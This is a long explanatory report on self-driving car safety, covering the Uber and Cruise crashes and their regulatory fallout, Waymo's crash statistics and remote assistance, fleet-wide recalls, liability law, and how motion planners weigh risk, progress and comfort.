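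People who had left everything to the computer took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, though they could still report the basic facts on the screen. The effect was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passively receiving decisions rather than making them. This was a laboratory task with no danger, and choosing a route is much slower than avoiding a pedestrian. But it suggests that an operator may need to think about what the car should do next as well as look at the road.

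Better automation can make the problem worse, because a supervisor who never sees a failure has less reason to expect one. Vasquez had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times with the software driving, about 800 miles in all. In Tempe the software gave no warning until it was too late. It gave no wrong advice for Vasquez to accept, so the crash doesn't fit the related weakness called automation bias.

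Uber should therefore have expected some operators to stop paying attention, though that does not excuse watching television at the wheel. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It had a camera pointed at every operator but seldom checked the recordings. After the crash, it returned to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

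### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and operator oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged none of the people who designed the braking rules, disabled the Volvo brake or removed the second operator.

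The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this outcome after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had only limited control, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish's examples include the staff at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them.

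Vasquez fits this description less well than they do. The brakes worked, the rule against phones was clear, and looking at the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so it is reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible. The argument applies better to how the blame was divided, since only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. Uber's managers had months to think about their choices and had evidence that operators were breaking the rules, while Vasquez failed at a task that the NTSB says people do very poorly.

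### The woman under the taxi

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the San Francisco crash and Cruise's dealings with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had also hired.

A woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal at about 9:29 p.m. She had passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph without braking. The collision threw her back towards the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi's software had predicted separately where the woman and the Nissan would go, but it did not account for what would happen if they collided. In the seconds after the collision, the taxi sped up from about 18 to 19 mph. It began braking only a quarter of a second before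 it hit her.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, which left:

2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 s

Exponent assumed that a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected danger at night, so most human drivers would probably have hit her too. But a machine that reacts in a few tenths of a second could have used those two seconds if its designers had programmed it to brake when a car hits someone in the next lane. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

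What the taxi did next is much harder to defend. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath:

- The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar units that helped to detect collisions could see only her raised leg. The software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the taxi.
- A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one. Instead of an emergency stop, the software chose to pull over into the outermost lane.
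- The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map marked the edge of the lane in the wrong place.
- The taxi moved forward about 6 metres, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The taxi might have gone further without the wheel fault, because Cruise programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet (about 30 metres) to find a place to pull over.

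Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to clear the road for other traffic, which is sensible after a minor bump but did not help the person under the car. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver would not have needed fast reactions to do better than the software, because the taxi had already stopped and only had to stay where it was.

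One of Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona said "you could see and hear the bumps", according to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify. Cruise told regulators that the remote staff were connected to the taxi when it moved forward but stepped in only after its final stop. The movement took about seven seconds, which may have been too little time for them to understand what was happening and intervene.

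### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. They included senior managers and some of the people about to brief officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from the taxi's cameras and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging unless someone asked.

In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, the presenter's internet connection kept failing, and the officials left without learning that the taxi had moved again. Cruise sent them the full video that afternoon. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, remembered playing the full video, though the connection was again poor. The DMV said the footage had ended at the taxi's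 first stop. An examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was correct. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

At the last meeting that day, with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, the video played properly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. This supports Cruise's claim that it was willing to show the video, but it also shows how much a home internet connection affected what the other agencies learned.

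Cruise had no such excuse for its written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report, which a paralegal drafted, left out the dragging. In a second report a week later, Cruise said it had no updates. It also kept telling journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after senior managers knew this was false.

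On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the taxi's behaviour suggested that Cruise's cars could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had hindered the department's oversight. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were the companies under scrutiny, concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm had access to 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise staff and contractors, but no regulators.

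### The penalties and the end of the service

Cruise soon stopped driverless rides in every city where it operated, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software that controlled how they responded to a collision. It also laid off about a quarter of its workforce, Fortune (2024) reported.

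The fines were small for a subsidiary on which GM had spent more than $10 billion:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to a federal investigation |

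In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. That is considerably worse than the well-meaning confusion described in Quinn Emanuel's findings. The department agreed to defer prosecuting Cruise if it kept to the terms, and no Cruise employee faced charges. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

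GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 and moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for its own cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. But by then the company had lost more than a year while Waymo, its main rival, kept carrying passengers, and losing the permit and the public's trust had harmed Cruise far more than the fines.

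### Who holds the evidence

Uber and Cruise each owned the best record of their own crash. In Tempe, the NTSB was able to check Uber's. Investigators compared the company's data with data from the Volvo's built-in recorder, obtained phone and streaming records, and watched police repeat the approach at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg. The video from Uber's outside cameras made the road look very dark, but investigators at the scene found that street lights would have made her visible. Someone who had seen only the video might have concluded that no driver could have avoided her.

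Cruise held almost all of the evidence in San Francisco. The Nissan's driver had fled, the woman was badly injured, and the taxi had no driver for police to question. Police had the taxi but let Cruise take it in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A Cruise contractor photographed a trail of blood on the street, and the photos went into Cruise's database. Regulators had the legal power to demand all of this, but on the first day they did not know what to ask for.

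A driverless car can record far more than a human witness remembers, so removing the driver doesn't have to make a crash harder to investigate. In Tempe, investigators used the logs to correct the operator's account. But a driver who sees something can tell the police without a company's permission, while the police get a recording only if the company hands it over or they know to demand it. Requiring companies to send the regulator every camera's complete recording within hours of an injury would solve much of this problem, though the rule would need to protect passengers and bystanders who appear in the footage.

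### Tesla, with and without a supervisor

In late 2026 the electric-car maker Tesla offers both arrangements. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must watch the road and remains legally the driver, which makes it Level 2 on the engineers' scale. The owner has much the same job as the operator in Tempe, but without a training course or an employer. A camera in the cabin checks whether the driver is paying attention. This is better than making recordings nobody reviews, but a driver can watch the road without being ready to act. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

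Courts have begun to divide the blame for such crashes. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, who was using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, reached down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. In August 2025 a jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla had told the family's lawyers that it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert the lawyers hired recovered it from the car's computer.

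Tesla's taxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla started carrying some Austin passengers without an employee in the car. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a person behind the wheel at that time, because Tesla did not have California's permits for driverless service. The California cars therefore had a human on the loop, while the Texas cars without an employee had no human in the loop for any danger too sudden for remote staff to handle.

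When one of its Austin taxis crashes, Tesla cannot blame an inattentive owner, so its software and remote staff will come under closer scrutiny. The public may still have little to examine, because Tesla had the crash descriptions withheld as confidential business information in the federal reports it filed for those taxis in 2025.

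## Waymo: the safety record, the remote staff and the failures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars have Level 4 automation, so nobody on board has to watch the road, and they give more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, which outsiders need to know to work out how often the cars crash for the distance they drive.

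By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
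|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

This is the strongest evidence that removing the driver can reduce injuries. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. They exclude crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked or touched nothing, because police records of human drivers don't count such vehicles either.

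Luck may have kept the number of serious crashes down to three. But a fleet that averaged nine over this distance would rarely have so few, and even nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways). Then it divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven to get a human crash rate. It counts vehicles because if two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has had a crash in 100 miles. Counting that as one crash in 200 miles would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

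Waymo then adjusts for crashes that the police never hear about. The federal regulator NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly, to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67. A sceptic can take the adjustment out again:

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which don't include this adjustment, show reductions at least as large.

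Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 5, the rate people would have if they drove the same routes. If the fleet's own rate is 1, that is 80% below the adjusted human rate but 67% below the unadjusted one. The adjustment is sensible, but it can change the result considerably. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages.

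Waymo's own researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025). Anyone can repeat the calculation with the data Waymo offers for download.

"Comparable" therefore describes the places and roads, not the drivers. The human figures include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for estimating how injuries change when a Waymo replaces an average car. It is less useful for judging whether a Waymo drives better than a sober professional, and Waymo says no public mileage data exist for taxi drivers or for sober drivers.

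Insurance claims allow a somewhat tougher comparison. Waymo (2024) reports a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

### Checks by outsiders

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged which of the crashes that companies had to report between 2021 and 2024 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. A company might file a report because a car scraped its underside on a kerb, which few human drivers would report.

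Waymo's driverless cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The 68% figure may understate the difference, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported, while human drivers fail to report about half of theirs.

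The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different things over different years, and 64 crashes divided among four cities leave very few in each. But Waymo's human benchmark is also highest in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the combined result is more trustworthy than the one for San Francisco.

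A more awkward problem is that driverless taxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure, while a car driven by a person always has at least one occupant. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those where the driverless car had a passenger, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates.

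As a rough test, suppose that every Waymo had carried somebody and that its injury rate had risen in the same proportion:

0.67 × 44 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.05

That is still 72% below the human benchmark of 3.77, and 59% below the benchmark before it is adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, whose safety doesn't depend on whether the taxi is empty. Removing the driver does protect the person who would otherwise have been driving, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

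Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure contradicts some people's suspicion that driverless cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

The improvement is greatest at junctions, where a driverless car can avoid running red lights. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles there, instead of an expected 404. The improvement is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, where the car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Waymo counts 88 of these, instead of an expected 169.

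Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may be weak evidence about today's version. Waymo pools the data from all its versions because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare. A new fault could therefore be hard to see in the total for some time.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

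Deaths are so rare that 271 million miles is too short a distance to measure their rate well. If deaths happen at random and 3 are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. This is the basis of the *rule of three*: if no deaths occur over a given distance, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by that distance.

3 ÷ 275,000,000 ≈ 1.09 per 100 million miles

That was the American death rate in 2013, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used in a 2016 calculation. The rate has since been somewhat higher, at about 1.2 in 2024. Waymo has driven nearly all of the 275 million miles, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran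 into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider.

With two deaths instead of none, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the national rate includes deaths in which a human driver was blameless, so a comparison with it should include these two. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for city taxis.

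Waymo therefore does not report deaths separately. More miles will help. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the company added about 100 million in the next six months. Until there are enough miles to assess deaths, the case for Waymo's safety rests on serious injuries, which usually come from the same kinds of crash as deaths.

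### What the remote staff can do

Waymo's cars drive without a person following each one on a screen, but they can ask for help. The exchange works roughly like this:

1. The software meets a scene that it cannot classify confidently, such as cones that may or may not close a lane.
2. The car sends a question and live camera pictures to a remote assistant. Depending on the scene, it keeps driving, slows down or waits.
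3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the answer with the data from its sensors, and can reject it.
5. The car drives on by itself.

Waymo's remote assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A separate team in the United States dealt with crashes and the police. That team could also move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, though Waymo said it had used this only in training.

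Reimer objects to calling the cars autonomous when so many people work behind the scenes. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its remote assistance follows industry best practices. The assistants help only with problems the software has detected. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to send them a question.

The remote staff who are there to judge context can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

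### When hundreds of cars ask at once

One assistant for 43 cars is enough when the cars need help at different times, but not when a single event makes them all need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

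Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But cars sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Some assumed numbers show how quickly this happens. If each answer takes half a minute, 70 assistants can give 140 a minute. Suppose 800 cars in one city ask at about the same time, and no car elsewhere needs anything:

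800 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes

The last car waits nearly six minutes in the middle of a junction. In practice it could wait longer, because cars elsewhere also need help and a car may need help again at the next junction.

Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation, instead of keeping more assistants in reserve. That removes the person from one more decision because of the number of cars, not a lack of time, since a stopped car can wait. The change is probably right for dead traffic lights, where a simple rule applies. It would be riskier in scenes where the software requests help because it can't determine what to do.

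### School buses, road works and patrol cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymos illegally passed its buses between August and late November 2025. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 cars, but the district kept recording new violations. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

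A district police official said that 98% of people who received one ticket for passing a bus never received another, while Waymo's system did not seem to be learning. The complaint is partly justified, because the update had not solved the problem. But the comparison is unfair because a fleet of hundreds of cars encounters far more buses than one driver does. A fair test would compare violations per stopped bus encountered, and neither the district nor Waymo has published that figure.

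Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, but suspended freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. It brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind.

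On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they kept entering places where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers testing as well as paid rides. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it also stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while continuing to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

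Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so the DMV's order doesn't contradict them. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the insurers' study has the same limit and that freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police.

Remote help is also less useful on freeways. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop and wait. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 290 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to understand a picture, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

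Injury counts leave out cars that drive through a closure without hitting anyone and cars that hold up an ambulance. A Waymo held one up for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data, according to The Verge Today, though a patient in the ambulance could die because of one. Regulators therefore need to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, and the DMV was right to act before a car hit a road worker.

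In all these failures, a temporary instruction overrode the ordinary rules of the road. A lane is open until workers close it, and a driver may pass a school bus until its stop sign comes out. These situations are also rare compared with normal junctions. But the cars may have failed for different reasons, such as not detecting a cone in one place and misunderstanding it in another, and the DMV's public statements do not show which. An inability to read people's intentions could explain the failure at the traffic break, where a driver has to understand what the patrol cars are trying to do. It is a poor explanation for the school bus failures, because a flashing light and a stop sign are standard signals with a fixed legal meaning.

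On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The fast braking probably made the injuries less serious. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should already have been going more slowly, since children were arriving for school and parked cars hid them from view.

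### The same error in every car

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. Minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had misjudged how the towed pickup would move. Two human drivers might also have made the same mistake, but they would have made it independently.

Waymo corrected the fault across its fleet. American law treats a dangerous software fault like a faulty brake, so a company has to file a recall even if it repairs the cars by sending them an update. Waymo's recalls in 2024 and 2025 were:

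| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudging the movement of a towed vehicle |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |

In November 2026 Waymo issued two more on a single day, and Carscoops, a car news site, reported that one of them still had no fix.

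Fleets have an advantage over human drivers when a repair works, because every car gets it, while a person who learns to look out for towed trucks improves only their own driving. When a repair fails, the whole fleet keeps making the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did around school buses in Austin. An update can also introduce a new fault in every car at once. Waymo could limit that danger by trying an update on a few cars first, but a short trial will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million miles.

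As a fleet of driverless cars grows, road workers face more incidents even if the software gets no worse. If a car mishandles a road closure once in 200,000 miles, a fleet driving 200,000 miles a week does so once a week, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week does so twenty times. This is a good argument for Reimer's view that driverless cars must become much safer than people as they spread, although a larger fleet also prevents more of the crashes that human drivers would have had.

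### Who answers for the car

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because state law did not provide for ticketing a car without a driver. The officers contacted the company instead. Texas had avoided this gap with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the driving system as the driver under traffic law.

Since 1 July 2026 California police have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice's effect depends on what the DMV does with it, because it is not a fine. The same law lets emergency services tell a company to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or keep away. This could keep more cars from arriving, though it would not have freed the ambulance in Austin.

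Restricting Waymo's permit is a stronger penalty than a ticket. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company the size of Alphabet, but losing access to every freeway in California reduces the service it can sell. The DMV can also restrict only the activity that went wrong, as it did in November, and leave the rest of the service running. That restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended Cruise's entire driverless service.

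Federal oversight relies on the companies' own reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 exempted many trivial collisions. Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, which is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

The companies' wording can also mislead. Jang had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read their written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the company's description in only 7. Human readers might do better, but Jang's result is a reason to rely on recorded facts such as damage, airbag deployment and injuries. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts themselves, but they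 warn that this will become impossible as fleets grow.

Britain has gone further in deciding in advance who is responsible. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody responsible on board, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the person riding in it commits no offence. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime, and special inspectors will investigate accidents, much as the NTSB does in America. The government planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

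The British Act also calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's lead over the average driver is large enough that it may well meet this standard on city streets. Proving it would require knowing how often careful drivers crash, and no public record separates their miles from those of other drivers.

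## What a driverless car optimises and what its passengers cannot ask of it

Britain's "careful and competent" standard and Waymo's crash figures both concern how well a car drives. A passenger may also want to escape an attacker, stop at once, get out at the right door or ride without a camera running. The car's behaviour on the road depends largely on its *objective function*, the quantity its software is built to maximise or minimise when choosing an action.

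### How a motion planner chooses

A *motion planner* is the software that decides where a car will go over the next few seconds. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) sets out a common method. The planner generates many candidate paths, such as keeping the same speed, slowing down or moving left. It gives each path a cost for every kind of fault, adds up the costs and carries out the cheapest path. Then it repeats the process with fresh sensor data. In simplified form, the total cost of a path is:

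J = w₁ × risk + w₂ × violations + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

Each *w* is a weight that sets how much a fault counts. The planner in *LookOut* (2021) is typical. It adds a penalty if a path overlaps with where the software expects another road user to be, and another if the path passes close to people or cars at high speed. Breaking the speed limit or entering a junction on red adds a penalty in proportion to the size of the violation. Hard braking and jerky movement also raise the total, while distance covered along the route lowers it. Engineers can tune the weights by hand, as they did for the expert planner in *QuAD* (2024), or have software learn them from data.

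Many planners from 2025 and 2026 instead use a neural network that produces a path directly. Some networks build the path piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Others, called *diffusion* planners, start with random noise and refine it into a path. The old priorities still enter, usually through a score like the one that *PlanWAM* (2026) defines:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

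NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays on the drivable part of the road, TTC whether it keeps clear of an imminent collision, EP how far it progresses along the route, and C how comfortable the ride is. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a path that hits a person scores zero, however quick and smooth it is.

Researchers use such scores at different stages. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses the score as the reward during training, so the network gradually shifts towards higher-scoring paths. A later training stage replaces it with a stricter reward for safety and for ending in the right place. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a similar score to train a second network, a critic, which picks the best of several paths while the car is driving. *Mosaic* (2026) stays closer to the older method by discarding unsafe paths and then ranking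 the rest by a weighted average in which comfort mostly breaks ties.

The formula has to reward progress because a car could otherwise avoid collisions by staying still. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner trained on safety rewards alone scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions but made little progress. Adding a reward for progress raised its overall score to 82.4, and adding one for comfort raised it to 85.3.

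None of these formulas has a term for what the passenger wants, apart from reaching the destination and having a smooth ride. A network that imitates human drivers could in principle learn how they flee from a threat, but very few recordings would show this. Taxi companies don't publish their full objective functions, so their cars may use terms that the research papers lack.

### A worked example: a blocked car

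The numbers in this example are invented. Late at night, two men stand in front of a driverless taxi and hit its windows while a passenger sits inside. The planner has three candidate paths: wait, reverse and turn round across a solid line, or push forward slowly.

Risk is the chance of injuring somebody outside the car and has a weight of 1,000. Each traffic violation adds a penalty of 10 points, and each minute of delay adds 1. Discomfort is a score for sharp movements and has a weight of 1.

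| Path | Risk | Violations | Delay | Discomfort | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reverse and turn round | 1 (0.1% chance) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Push forward | 50 (5% chance) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 61 |

Waiting easily scores better than moving because the software measures discomfort by how the car moves. A stationary car has a discomfort score of zero, even if its passenger is terrified.

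Now add a fifth term, the chance that the attackers injure the passenger, with the same weight of 1,000. Suppose the chance is 3% if the car waits and 0.2% if it leaves:

- Wait: 6 + 30 = 36
- Reverse and turn round: 14 + 2 = 16
- Push forward: 61 + 2 = 63

The car reverses away, as most human drivers would. But suppose another car has stopped behind it and one of the men picks up a hammer, raising the chance of injury from waiting to 10%. The penalty for waiting is now 106 points and the penalty for pushing forward is still 63, so the car drives at the men.

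A court might excuse a human driver who did that in self-defence. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers in Car* asks whether the same legal standards could reasonably apply to a machine. The machine would also have to recognise an attack, and most people who stand in front of a taxi are harmless. Suppose people block a fleet's cars 10,000 times a month and ten of those cases are attacks. If the software recognises nine of the ten but also mistakes 1% of the harmless cases for attacks, it raises about 100 false alarms. Pushing forward each time would injure:

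100 × 0.05 = 5 harmless people

It would prevent about one passenger injury, since each of the nine real rescues reduces the risk by about 10 percentage points. The injured might include protesters, drunk football fans and someone trying to point out a flat tyre.

A safer design would rule out any path with more than, say, a 1% chance of hurting somebody outside, whatever the threat to the passenger. The car could then reverse but never push through a crowd. The same 100 false alarms would lead to 0.1 injuries a month, and most would cause only a needless turn. A passenger with attackers on every side would still be trapped.

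### Passengers under attack

A similar case occurred in San Francisco in January 2026, when a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says that Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby and told the passengers they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

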